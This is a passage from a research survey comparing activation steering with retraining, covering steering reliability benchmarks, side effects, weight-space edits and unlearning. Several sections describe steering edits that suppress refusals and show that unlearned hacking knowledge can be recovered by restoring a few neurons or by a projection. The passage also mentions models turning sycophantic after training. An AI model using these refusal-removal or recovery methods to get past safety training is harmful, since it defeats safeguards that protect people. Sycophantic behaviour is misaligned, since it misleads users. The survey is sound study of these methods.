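*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024), by a different team from ActFlow's, measured the effect of steering on each input separately, which earlier studies had not done. The team steered Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat on 40 sets of two-answer questions. Most sets test one trait of an assistant, such as a wish to survive or a preference for quick rewards. The team used Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA), a version of the difference of means that attaches each of the two answers to the same question, records the activations at the answer letter and averages the differences over all the questions.

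To measure the effect, they computed

m = logit(answer that shows the trait) − logit(other answer)

at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, and fitted a straight line to the results. They call the slope of this line steerability. If m rises steadily from −1 to 2 over that range, the slope is 1. A negative slope means that pushing the model towards the trait makes it less likely to choose the answer that shows it.

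Slopes varied widely within every dataset, and every dataset contained some inputs with negative slopes. In several datasets almost half of the inputs moved the wrong way, which is what one would expect from a vector unrelated to the trait, so the edit had failed there. Datasets where a smaller but still sizeable share moved the wrong way are more worrying for a developer, because the average can look good even though the edit makes those inputs worse. Shafran and Geva's formula allows for this, since the same push can favour a concept's tokens in one text and competing tokens in another.

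Some of the variation came from the answer format. The team had randomised whether "A" or "B" marked the answer that showed the trait, so the vector should not have favoured either letter. But the models were often easier to steer when that answer had a particular letter, or when it was "Yes" rather than "No". The favoured letter differed between datasets. For example, steering worked better towards B on questions about accepting correction and towards A on questions about self-awareness.

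The letter affects how far the edit moves the model. The familiar bias toward the first option, whatever the question, instead affects where the model starts, and a developer can correct for it. The team had already balanced the training examples, so balancing them does not remove the letter's effect. In some datasets the letter and the "Yes" or "No" explained much of the variation between inputs, but in others most of it remained unexplained.

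Tan and colleagues did not fine-tune a model on the same questions. Fine-tuning, like any change that improves an average, can make individual answers worse, so their results cannot show which method does so more often. They also tested only two models, both now old, and only on multiple-choice questions.

### Predicting which behaviours will respond

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for an explanation in the activations used to build the vector. Braun tested one model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, on 36 datasets from the same collection, using 250 questions to build each vector and 500 to test it. Steering moved about a third of the inputs the wrong way, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets.

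One property that predicted reliability was how well the individual questions agreed on a direction. Let Δᵢ be the difference between the two activations for question i, and let s be the average of these differences, which is the steering vector. Braun measured the cosine between each Δᵢ and s. If the differences disagree, they partly cancel, and the vector comes out short. When they all have the same length L, the average cosine is exactly

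|s|²/(L|s|) = |s|/L,

because the average of Δᵢ·s is s·s. In the most steerable datasets a typical difference was about twice as long as the vector, which corresponds to an average cosine of about 0.5. In the least steerable ones it was more than four times as long, which corresponds to a cosine below 0.25.

The other useful property was the distance between the two classes along s, relative to the spread within each class. This is the ratio d from the earlier discussion of probes, measured along the difference of means. Where the classes overlapped heavily, the edit had a weaker effect and shifted more inputs in the wrong direction. A developer can compute both properties from the training activations before generating any steered text.

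A probe's accuracy is a less useful warning. When Braun projected the activations onto the direction found by logistic regression, the two classes hardly overlapped, even in the less steerable datasets. This separation shows little because the classifier was trained on the same 1,000 activations, and a linear classifier can separate almost any 1,000 points in 4,096 dimensions, whatever their labels. The size of the gap between the classes was still somewhat informative, since it was larger in the more steerable datasets.

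Better training data did not make the vectors more reliable. Most vectors changed little beyond about 150 training pairs, at which point their cosine similarity to the vector from 500 pairs was above 0.95. Braun also compared seven kinds of training prompt, some with an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour and some with worked examples. The resulting vectors pointed in different directions, with cosine similarities as low as 0.07, but none of the prompts was consistently better. Depending on the prompt, the vectors moved between 29% and 43% of inputs the wrong way.

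Adding instructions to the prompts made the differences agree much more closely, and for most datasets ten pairs gave nearly the same vector as the full set. However, the edits were no more reliable. The instruction probably added the same component to every difference, which raised the agreement without revealing more about the behaviour. Agreement therefore helps to rank behaviours when the prompt format stays the same, but raising it artificially does not make edits more reliable.

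Braun concludes that adding one constant vector is too simple a change for some behaviours. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) similarly argues that when a model encodes a concept nonlinearly, the difference of means may not line up with the directions that affect the output, and steering then fails even though the information is present. Fine-tuning does not have this limit because it can change how the model computes its response to each input. That is a reason to expect fine-tuning to be more reliable on such behaviours, but neither study tested this.

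### Taking a vector to a new prompt

Developers usually build a steering vector from one kind of prompt and then use it on many others. Tan and colleagues built vectors from plain questions, then applied them to prompts with an added instruction that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, either in the system prompt or at the start of the user's message. Behaviours that were easy to steer on the original prompts were mostly easy to steer on the new ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. The average effect was smaller on the new prompts, especially in Qwen.

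A smaller effect might only mean that the new prompt makes the model harder to steer with any vector. To allow for this, Tan and colleagues divided the effect of the transferred vector by the effect of a vector built for the new prompt. By this measure, vectors transferred better when the unedited model behaved similarly under both prompts. The pattern is weak, with a correlation between transfer and the gap in behaviour of −0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen. It is still a problem because developers mostly want an edit for behaviour that the model does not already show, and the team points out that vectors tend to generalise less well there.

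### One fixed strength, six changes of condition

Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, made the test closer to real use by fixing an edit's strength once. They chose the strength on separate calibration questions and allowed no further adjustment. Each edit then had to pass three gates:

1. For control, the edited model had to give the target answer an average probability of at least 0.70, and at least 0.15 more than the unedited model did. There were also requirements for accuracy and for consistency between inputs.
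2. For general ability, average accuracy on four unrelated benchmarks could fall by no more than 2 percentage points.
3. For robustness, the probability of the target answer had to stay above 80% of its original value in every one of six stress tests.

The stress tests relabelled the options from letters to numbers, told the model that an AI governance body was evaluating it, and translated the questions into Chinese. They also added a rule for the model to obey, rebuilt the vector from less data, and encoded the question in Base64, which turns text into strings of letters and digits.

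The table gives results for a dataset about refusing requests. The last four columns show the probability of the target answer under stress as a share of its probability on ordinary prompts. The benchmark calls its probe edit ITI, but this version adds the probe's weights to the residual stream at one layer. Li and colleagues edited selected attention heads and mostly used differences of means, so the results are weak evidence of how well their method can work.

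| Model | Edit | Target probability, before and after | Change in general accuracy | New labels | Role prompt | Chinese | Base64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Difference of means | 0.65, 0.77 | +1.5 points | 103% | 104% | 94% | 66% |
| | ITI (probe) | 0.65, 0.77 | −11.3 | 96% | 94% | 92% | 66% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | Difference of means | 0.67, 0.75 | −0.5 | 103% | 115% | 89% | 64% |
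| | ITI (probe) | 0.67, 0.75 | −6.0 | 105% | 117% | 91% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Difference of means | 0.62, 0.66 | −1.8 | 92% | 92% | 85% | 76% |
| | ITI (probe) | 0.62, 0.65 | −7.3 | 92% | 98% | 94% | 75% |
| Gemma-7B | Difference of means | 0.42, 0.58 | +0.3 | 97% | 107% | 103% | 83% |
| | ITI (probe) | 0.42, 0.64 | −5.3 | 95% | 105% | 94% | 72% |

All eight edits failed the control gate. On the Llama and Qwen models, the improvement was too small. On Gemma it was large enough, but the final probability stayed below 0.70. Ding and colleagues set these thresholds after inspecting results on development data, and some edits would have passed under different thresholds. The measurements are therefore more informative than the pass/fail results.

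The clearest result came from the gate for general ability, which the difference-of-means edit passed on all four models and the probe edit failed on all four. On both Llama models the two edits raised the target probability equally, but the probe edit lowered general accuracy by 11 points on one and 6 on the other, while the difference-of-means edit hardly lowered it. This agrees with Sadeghi and Becker's finding that probe weights usually steer less for the same amount of disturbance.

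Only the difference-of-means edit on Gemma passed the robustness gate, and it passed because it had little effect to begin with. When the questions were in Base64, every edited model gave the target answer a probability of about 0.5, which is chance with two options, possibly because the models could not read them. Edits that had worked well on ordinary prompts therefore lost a larger share of their original value than edits that had hardly worked. The Gemma edit fell from only 0.58 to 0.48, so it kept 83% of its original value. Without the Base64 test, seven of the eight edits would have passed.

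The other stress tests have a related weakness, because they compare the edited model with itself, not with an unedited model under the same stress. If translation made the edit useless but did not affect the unedited Llama-2-7B, the target probability would fall from 0.77 back to the unedited model's 0.65, which is 84% of the edited value and enough to pass. The scores near 100% for new labels and role prompts are encouraging, but they do not prove that the edits still had an effect. The unedited Qwen might also refuse less often in Chinese, so the edited model's 85% there does not prove that the edit failed.

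Ding and colleagues did not run these tests on a fine-tuned model. SteerScope includes a matched comparison for changes of language, in which LoRA and full fine-tuning also lost part of their gain. The benchmark has no such comparison for role prompts or relabelled answers, so it cannot show that retraining would have held up better.

### Training the model after the edit

Training a model again can weaken an edit written into its weights. In the experiments by Glass and colleagues, supervised fine-tuning undid most of the effect of an edit that suppressed refusals, although the change to the weights remained. Another embedded edit, which made answers shorter, survived better on average. The table shows the average length of answers to requests for a very brief summary, and the share of harmful requests that each model refused.

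| Model | Tokens: original | Edited | Edited, then fine-tuned | Refusals: original | Edited | Edited, then fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82 | 53 | 53 | 97% | 8% | 63% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 170 | 85 | 70 | 96% | 1% | 51% |
| Llama-3-8B | 130 | 76 | 64 | 98% | 4% | 45% |
| Qwen3-14B | 31 | 17 | 27 | 99% | 12% | 86% |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 127 | 72 | 128 | 60% | 4% | 62% |

Glass and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data. Roughly one example in a thousand contained a refusal, which opposed the first edit, while few examples opposed short answers. The same training barely changed how often unedited models refused, so the return of refusals in the edited models shows that training reversed the edit. But the data cannot explain everything, because training on the same examples made SOLAR lose its brevity completely and left the three Llama models at least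 as brief as before.

Fine-tuning restored at most 2% of the weights' strength along the edited direction in any run, and it reversed less than 1% of the edit as a whole. It changed the weights more along that direction than along random ones, but these changes were nearly at right angles to the pattern the edit had altered, with an average cosine of 0.07. The models must have recovered the old behaviour by another route, which the team did not trace.

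Both edits remained almost intact after reinforcement learning. But reinforcement learning used different data from the supervised training, and its signal against the refusal edit was much sparser, so this result does not show that it generally weakens edits less. Repeating the supervised training with varying numbers of refusals would show how much contrary training an edit can withstand.

It is unknown whether a trained behaviour would have lasted longer, because the team did not fine-tune a model to write short answers and then put it through the same further training. They list this as a limitation of the study. Trained behaviour is not permanent either. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that fine-tuning on data unrelated to safety can make a model more toxic, less fair and less safe overall. So the fact that later training can undo an edit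 is not by itself a reason to prefer retraining.

### Measuring changes outside the target

*SteeringSafety* measures how editing one of a model's behaviours affects the others. It covers 18 datasets in nine areas, including hallucination, social bias, reasoning, moral and political judgement, and what it calls social behaviours (sycophancy, favouring particular brands, claiming human traits and trying to keep the user talking). Siu and colleagues tested five ways of building and applying a direction on Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The edits aimed to reduce hallucination or bias, or to suppress refusal as a test of how robust a model's safety training is.

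Let y be the score on a dataset before the edit and y′ the score after it. On the target, effectiveness is the average of

(y′ − y)/(1 − y),

the share of the possible improvement that the edit achieves. On all the other datasets, entanglement is

√(average of (y′ − y)²).

Suppose the edit lowers the score on one of four other datasets by 10 points and leaves the rest unchanged. Entanglement is then √(100/4) = 5 points, although the average change is only 2.5. If one score falls by 10 points and another rises by 10, entanglement is 7.1 points, although the average change is zero. The measure gives extra weight to large changes and counts improvements as well as damage. It shows how predictable an edit is, but only the individual scores show whether the model got better or worse.

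Reasoning hardly changed, with entanglement below 2 points for every type of edit. Social behaviours and moral and political judgement changed most, by more than 10 points on Llama and about 5 on the other two models. The largest drop in any social behaviour was 76%. A developer who checks an edit only on knowledge and reasoning benchmarks is therefore testing the areas where side effects are smallest.

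The political results show how hard it is to predict an edit's side effects from its target. An edit meant to reduce one form of hallucination, in which the model contradicts the supplied text, made Gemma agree more often with left-leaning opinions and Llama with right-leaning ones. Across the benchmark, edits against hallucination produced political shifts of up to 28% to the left and 25% to the right.

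Two edits with the same purpose can also have different side effects. On Llama, CAA and a method based on principal component analysis (which finds the direction in which the activations vary most) both greatly reduced claims that no source supports. The principal-component method also reduced contradictions of the supplied text, while CAA increased them, so the drop in unsupported claims did not show which edit was better overall.

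Siu and colleagues tried two safeguards. The first is a filter that discards any setting that changes next-token probabilities on ordinary instructions by more than a fixed amount. Without it, edits for refusal and hallucination had larger effects, but entanglement often more than doubled. The second is a gate, like the one in Conditional Activation Steering, that applies the edit only when a prompt resembles the target kind. For refusal, gating kept the larger effect and brought entanglement back to about the filtered level. For hallucination, gating was usually the most effective option and added only a little entanglement.

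Gating worked badly for social bias, because the test questions looked so much like ordinary prompts that the gate often fired when it should not have. The edit against contradictions still had side effects with the gate in place, making Llama more biased and less accurate on moral questions.

The researchers hypothesise that directions for different behaviours overlap because a model has to store more concepts than it has dimensions, but they did not test this.

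Fine-tuning has similar side effects. Siu and colleagues cite studies in which reinforcement learning from human feedback made models more sycophantic, more politically biased and less truthful. But their benchmark contains no fine-tuned model, so it cannot be used to compare the side effects of an edit with those of retraining that has the same effect on the target. The closest matched evidence concerns general skills. In *Don't Lose Focus*, LoRA and one version of ITI both cut Llama's ability to solve school mathematics problems by more than half.

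### Safety side effects of preventative steering

Preventative steering, in which developers add a trait's vector during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards, seemed to have few side effects because it largely preserved MMLU scores. Tang and colleagues tested whether it changed a model's resistance to harmful requests. They fine-tuned three models on data that taught either hallucination or sycophancy, with the vector at strengths from 0 (ordinary fine-tuning) to 3. They measured safety by the success rate of attacks on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, where a lower rate is better.

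| Model | Hallucination data, no vector | Hallucination data, strength 3 | Sycophancy data, no vector | Sycophancy data, strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 8.2% | 11.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 20% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 48% | 48% |

Steering against hallucination cut attack success by 39 to 85 points, although MMLU varied by no more than 2.1 points across every range of strengths and the text stayed coherent. The steering changed refusals more than it changed hallucination, its intended target. At strength 3 the models still scored 70% or higher for hallucination, and most of the safety improvement had already appeared at strengths that left hallucination above 96%.

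The baseline model had already been fine-tuned on the hallucination data, which seems to have weakened its refusals by itself. Without any vector, attacks succeeded far more often after training on hallucination data than after training on sycophancy data (61% against 8% on Llama). Steering may therefore have prevented some of the damage from fine-tuning rather than made the original model safer. The team did not report HarmBench results for the original models, so it is unclear how close the steered models came to matching them.

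Tang and colleagues fine-tuned on the same data with and without the vector, and fine-tuning alone had the worse side effect. But this compares retraining with retraining plus an edit. They also steered the original models without fine-tuning them, but measured only the trait and the coherence of the text there, so their experiment cannot show whether an edit on its own is safer than retraining. Other researchers have found that harmless-looking edits can weaken a model's refusals, so an improvement like this one can't be relied on. Each result also comes from a single training run.

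Steering against sycophancy had smaller effects, which differed between safety tests. On Llama, HarmBench attacks succeeded slightly more often, while compliance with unsafe requests on XSTest fell from 8.5% to about 6.5%. On Qwen2.5-14B, compliance on XSTest rose from 42% to 59% but the HarmBench score did not change, so a developer who ran only HarmBench would have missed the effect.

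## Whether retraining changes a model more deeply than an edit

Retraining and editing are less different than they look, because a developer can write the most common edits into the model's weights and get exactly the same outputs. This weakens a common reason for preferring retraining, which is the belief that it fixes the source of a fault while an edit only covers it up. If that belief were right, retraining would be the better repair even where an edit scored just as well.

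### Edits as weight changes

Steering after a layer is equivalent to adding αv to that layer's bias. Projection changes the weight matrix instead. If h = Wx and d is a direction of length 1, removing d from h gives

h − (d·h)d = Wx − d(dᵀWx) = (I − ddᵀ)Wx,

so the developer can replace W with (I − ddᵀ)W, which is W − d(dᵀW). The subtracted matrix is a single column multiplied by a single row, which makes this a rank-one change. It has the same form as a LoRA correction of rank 1, except that its numbers come from a formula and not from training.

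For example, let W be the identity matrix and d = (0.6, 0.8). The new matrix is [[0.64, −0.48], [−0.48, 0.36]], which maps the input (2, 1) to (0.8, −0.6). The original matrix W gives h = (2, 1), and subtracting the component of h along d, which is 2d = (1.2, 1.6), gives the same answer.

This removes d only from what one layer adds. To keep d out of the whole residual stream, the developer has to make the same change to every matrix and bias that writes to the stream, including the matrix that supplies the initial vectors.

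Retraining can do much more than a probe-guided edit. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes each MLP neuron as a steering vector gated by context, because the neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its current activation, to the residual stream. A model with 8 billion parameters may have several hundred thousand neurons. Unlike the standard edits, retraining can change when each neuron activates and what it adds, and it can make one layer compute a signal that a later layer uses.

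Several experiments from 2026 tested how much of this freedom retraining uses in practice.

### Reinforcement learning that fixed vectors can imitate

*RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (Meral, Oktay and colleagues, 2026) studied image and video generators, which turn random noise into images or video over a few dozen steps. Other teams had already used reinforcement learning to make these models spell requested words correctly, put the right objects in a scene or produce images that people prefer. These skills seem to require a different change for every prompt.

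The researchers froze the original generators and added fixed vectors to the outputs of their blocks (layers). The vectors could differ between blocks, between early and late steps, and between text and image tokens, but they were the same for every prompt. One image model had 188 vectors containing 0.29 million numbers in total, compared with 18.8 million in the LoRA correction trained by reinforcement learning. The researchers adjusted the vectors by gradient descent, without using the reward, until the frozen model's predictions came close to the tuned model's.

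The table shows how much of the tuned model's reward improvement the vectors recovered. The third column uses a simpler method, which takes the average difference between the two models' activations.

| Image model | Skill rewarded | Average activation change | Fitted vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5-M | Spelling requested text | 21.5% | 94.4% |
| SD3.5-M | Composing objects | 12.2% | 95.9% |
| SD3.5-M | Human preference | 61.0% | 90.8% |
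| SD3.5-M, tuned without a penalty for drift | Human preference | 70.8% | 95.2% |
| FLUX.1-dev | Human preference (PickScore) | 64.7% | 90.0% |
| FLUX.1-dev | Human preference (HPSv2.1) | 79.0% | 96.3% |

On two video models, the fitted vectors recovered 90% and 112% of the improvement. The team also ran reinforcement learning on the frozen SD3.5-M, training only the vectors. The gains exceeded those of ordinary reinforcement learning by 5% for spelling and 4% for preference.

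A fixed vector can have different effects on different prompts because the frozen layers process it together with the prompt. Let m be the share of its attention that an image token gives to the text tokens. Attention compares the image token's query q with a key for each text token. If every text key moves by the same vector δ, the new share m′ satisfies

m′/(1 − m′) = [m/(1 − m)] × exp(q·δ/√n),

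where n is the length of the query in entries. Starting from m = 0.5, the share rises to 0.73 for a token with q·δ/√n = 1 and falls to 0.27 for one with −1. In a test of this route, Meral and colleagues gave the image tokens the original text keys and values in place of the shifted ones. The vectors then kept only 20.5% of their gain on spelling, and the model tuned by reinforcement learning kept only 26.4% of its own.

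Edits built from averages gave less encouraging results. The average change pointed in nearly the right direction on preference but was too short, and on spelling it missed most of what was needed. When the researchers removed the fitted vectors' component along the average change, the remainder still produced 96% of the vectors' gain. A fixed vector that can replace retraining may therefore exist even when it can't be found by taking a difference of means.

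The weight update itself is also more than a fixed vector. Two of the LoRA corrections kept only 43% and 63% of their gain when the team cut them to rank one. The fitted vectors for spelling recovered 94% of the reward but closed only 69% of the gap between the original and tuned models' predictions, so the tuned model differs from the original in ways the reward does not measure.

Image generators also differ greatly from assistants that answer questions. But Meral and colleagues cite experiments by Sinii and colleagues in which steering vectors trained on a mathematics reward matched or nearly matched full reinforcement learning in language models. Fixed vectors may therefore be enough for many skills that a model already partly has.

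### GPT-6 Astra's edit to a small Qwen model

In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make a small open model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, better at mathematics without gradient training. When Qwen reasons before answering, it tends to repeat the same few lines until it runs out of tokens. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, and accuracy on the 500 mathematics problems in MATH-500 rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Takehi and colleagues present this as a new way of optimising networks, in which a language model reasons directly about weights.

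Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, argue that Astra was doing activation steering. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, describes the procedure:

1. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a productive piece of reasoning and a version that looped.
2. It averaged Qwen's activations over each group, took the difference and scaled it to length 1. This is the loop direction u.
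3. In layers 15 and 19, it chose the 64 columns of the MLP's output matrix that added most along u in looping text.
4. It replaced those columns of W with the same columns of W − 6uuᵀW.

The last step uses a factor of 6, which turns a component a along u into −5a, so columns that used to push the model towards looping now push it away. A factor of 1 would make the step a projection, which only removes the component. At each token the edit adds (k·x)u, where x holds the MLP's internal activations and k has one number per edited column. Because the direction is fixed and the strength depends linearly on the current activations, Wang and colleagues call the edit a special case of context-dependent steering. They improved it further by training k while keeping Astra's direction.

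The dependence on context probably helps. In *A Bias in Disguise*, Syed (2026) found that before the edit, the chosen neurons added 40% to 56% more along u in looping text than in reasoning that finished. Reversing their contribution therefore pushes harder when the model is looping, much as a gate would. In Astra's trials on training problems, a random direction raised accuracy from about 9% to 12.5%, while the final edit raised it to 55%.

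Syed also tested ordinary gradient training on the same fault, using Qwen's own correct answers as training data and changing only the weights with the largest gradients. Changing 140 weights raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 15.4% to 39.0% with a limit of 4,096 tokens. Of those weights, 113 belonged to four channels (single entries of a layer's internal activations) whose values hardly varied from token to token. One of the four averaged −2.69, with a standard deviation of 0.07. Adding Δ to the column of weights that carries this channel into the residual stream therefore adds roughly −2.69Δ to the layer's output at every token. Training had in effect created a bias term, which this Qwen model lacks in these layers.

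To check this, Syed trained only the weights of the four channels, then replaced the weight change with three fixed vectors added to the original model. On 96 problems, the original model scored 11.5%, the retrained model 42.7%, and the original model with the three vectors 45.8%. The vectors could replace retraining in this case because retraining had itself produced a steering edit.

That equivalence holds for the four channels, but in a larger version with 1,398 trained weights, the weights outside those channels had more effect on their own than the weights inside them. Still, a LoRA correction that changed 409 million weights scored 41.0%, no better than the 1,398-weight version.

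The fault was also shallow. The original Qwen already scored 41.0% with its reasoning mode switched off, so most of the gain came from making that mode usable. Barry notes that Astra could not meaningfully improve the math performance of Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops.

### Unlearning that hides knowledge

Unlearning is retraining meant to make a model forget something, usually dangerous knowledge. If retraining goes deeper than an edit, unlearning should show it, because its purpose is removal. Shone and Dunlap at Anthropic studied public models that other researchers had trained to forget facts useful for hacking. They conclude that most of the methods they tested seem to hide the knowledge without removing it.

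凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives details of the tests, which used a cybersecurity benchmark of 1,987 multiple-choice questions. When the models had to pick A, B, C or D, some scored close to 25%, the score expected from guessing. The researchers then compared the probabilities that each model assigned to the full text of the four answers. 14 of the 23 models still gave the right answer the highest probability on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

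The methods hid the knowledge in two main ways. Some made text about cybersecurity act like a trigger that disrupted the model's later computation. Others let the answer form in the middle layers, then suppressed it near the output by strengthening neurons that are active on all text, typically by a factor of 3 to 50.

In several models, restoring a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier behaviour brought some of the suppressed answers back to first place. An even simpler edit worked on the models retrained with K-FADE and CUT. Cybersecurity questions shifted these models' activations in a common direction, and the researchers used a projection to remove it. This undid much of the effect of retraining, raising the share of questions on which the right answer ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%.

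The other nine models may have lost the knowledge, or they may still contain it in a form that this comparison misses. Real forgetting may require larger changes, since Shone and Dunlap found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026) that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Unlearning that only hides knowledge can still have some value, because it makes the knowledge harder for an ordinary user to reach.

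### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on many examples of one kind can also leave a fixed shift in a model's activations. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models trained to have a known peculiarity, such as false beliefs about baking cakes or a habit of giving risky financial advice. The experimenters ran each model, before and after fine-tuning, on 10,000 ordinary texts unrelated to the fine-tuning data and averaged the differences in activations at each of the first five tokens.

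Adding a multiple of this average to the fine-tuned model's activations made it write text that resembled its training data. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model trained on financial advice recommended high-growth stocks. An AI agent that could see these traces identified the broad aim of the fine-tuning more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models.

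Removing the shift made the models worse on their fine-tuning data and better on unrelated text, which showed that it was part of what they had learned. But the experimenters suspect that it is a form of overfitting to very uniform examples. Mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed the shift, though in some cases the model then learned less of what it was meant to learn. The experimenters warn that broader training, such as training a language model to be an assistant, may not produce the same kind of shift.

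### Where training goes further

Fixed vectors did less well when training had to teach something new. Meral and colleagues invented six people, generated ten pictures of each and fine-tuned an image model to draw them. Vectors fitted to these fine-tuned models recovered 68% to 83% of the improvement in likeness. A LoRA correction with the same number of parameters recovered 81% to 91% and beat the vectors for every person. The vectors often produced someone with the right general appearance but a different face. After reinforcement learning, a LoRA correction of the same size had no detectable advantage over the vectors. This fits the idea that reinforcement learning mostly brought out what the generators could already do, while a new face required changes that depend on the input.

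Training can also produce the same behaviour in more than one way. When Grant and colleagues deleted the part of the training signal that lay along a malice direction at every layer, the model still became almost as malicious as it did without the deletion. An edit along that direction alone could not have reproduced everything the training changed. An edit may still suppress the resulting behaviour, but a developer can't assume that blocking one direction will prevent the trait.

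*Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* offers more direct evidence for changing weights. Its method fine-tunes one copy of a model to show a behaviour and another to show the opposite, then subtracts one copy's weight changes from the other's. The developer adds a multiple of the difference to the original model's weights, or subtracts it. In tests that included sycophancy, this often generalised further than activation steering and gave stronger control in new settings before general abilities suffered. This may be because the effect of the weight change ΔW on a layer's output, ΔWx, varies with the input x, whereas activation steering adds a constant vector.

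### What "deeper" should mean

We can judge how deep a repair goes by whether it lasts, how widely it applies and whether it removes the unwanted ability. Whether the developer changed the weights is a poor guide, because the same edit can be made in the weights or outside them.

Persistence is how well a change survives later training. A weight edit that suppressed refusals lost most of its effect under further fine-tuning. Unlearning can be fragile too. 凤凰网 describes a 2024 experiment in which Deeb and Roger fine-tuned models on some of the facts that unlearning was supposed to have removed. Accuracy on other facts, which could not be deduced from the first set, returned to 88% of its level before unlearning.

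Breadth is how far a change carries over to new kinds of input, and it depends heavily on the data. Syed trained 139,750 of Qwen's weights on 7,111 answers to mathematics problems. This made the model finish its reasoning on other mathematics questions, but it finished on only 36 of 164 programming tasks, compared with 61 for the original model. With Astra's edit, whose direction came from eight short texts, the model finished on 105. The numbers of correct programs differed much less, so the edit's advantage was mainly in stopping the loops.

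Removal is the hardest of the three to establish, because a model that never shows an ability may still have it. A low score on a multiple-choice test is not enough. Stronger evidence would be that the right answers no longer rank first in any format, and that neither reversing a few internal changes nor training on related facts restores them. Projection does not guarantee removal either, since a model may hold other copies of the same information.

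## How to check that an edit works for the right reason

When an edit changes what a model writes, the developer still has to find out why. For example, a developer might edit a model to stop it from giving in to displeased users. The weakest claim the developer could make is that the edited model gives in less often. A stronger claim is that this happens because the edit changed the model's representation of the user's displeasure. The strongest is that the unedited model was using this representation when it gave in.

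| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The edit changed the behaviour | Counts of changed replies on new conversations, compared with the effect of random edits |
| The behaviour changed because the representation changed | An independent measurement of what the edit did to this concept and to others, and behaviour that follows the concept in both directions |
| The unedited model normally uses the representation | Swaps of natural activations between matched conversations that change the reply |

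Some developers need only the first claim. The other two matter because they give a reason to expect the edit to work in untested conversations.

### Tests that are too easy to pass

In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained logistic-regression probes and used the probes' weights to steer models. As in MERA, they calculated how far to push each activation so that the probe's output would reach a target.

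Steering counted as successful if the probe's probability ended above 0.9999, or below 0.0001 when steering away from the concept. The success rate was 100% for all four concepts in both directions.

The calculation guarantees that the probe's output reaches the target, whatever later layers do with the activation, so even a probe trained on random labels would succeed every time. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that reaching the target does not guarantee good text, and they had a language model rate texts written from neutral film-review prompts. On a scale from 1 to 10, the intended sentiment rose from 1.74 without steering to 2.88 with it. The edit had an effect, but a much smaller one than the success rate suggests.

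A change in the text is better evidence, but it does not show what the direction means. If each direction stood for one concept, adding more of it should produce more of that concept, and adding two directions together should produce both concepts. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found exceptions to both. Hewitt used gradient descent to learn a single vector that steers a model for a different task at each of four strengths, with only one of them making the text negative in tone. Hewitt also learned two vectors that each steer for their own task but, when added together, steer for an unrelated third.

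One objection is that these vectors are artificial because an optimiser produced them, whereas a difference of means comes from the model's own activations. Hewitt sees no reason to call a difference of means more natural and asks anyone who does to define "natural". The experiments show that such vectors exist, but not how often ordinary steering vectors behave this way. A developer who has tried a vector at only one strength cannot rule out that it does.

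### When an edit wakes a dormant pathway

An edit can have exactly the predicted effect while bypassing the part of the model that normally does the work. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion. They studied swaps, in which a researcher runs a model on input B but takes part of an activation from its run on input A. A swap along a direction v of length 1 replaces the activation h(B) with

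h(B) + (v·h(A) − v·h(B))v.

Their simplest example is a network that takes a number x, stores it as the activation (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second entry plus the third, so the output is x. The first entry varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second would affect the output if it changed, but it is always zero, so only the third carries x from the input to the output.

Swapping along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 changes the activation from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output changes from 1 to 5, just as if the input had changed. Swapping only the first entry, or only the second, would leave the output at 1. The swap along v works because v combines the first entry, which varies with x but does not affect the output, with the second, which affects the output but is normally zero.

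Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. When a sentence mentions Mary and John and then has John hand something to someone, the model predicts "Mary", partly by tracking which name came first. They used gradient descent to learn one direction inside an MLP that earlier research had found to contribute little to this task, and another in the residual stream just after it. Swapping these directions makes the model act as if the names had appeared in the other order. In the table, a loss of more than 100% means the average preference for the correct name reversed.

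| What they swapped | Preference for the right name lost | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part that nothing reads | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual-stream activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that the most relevant later heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

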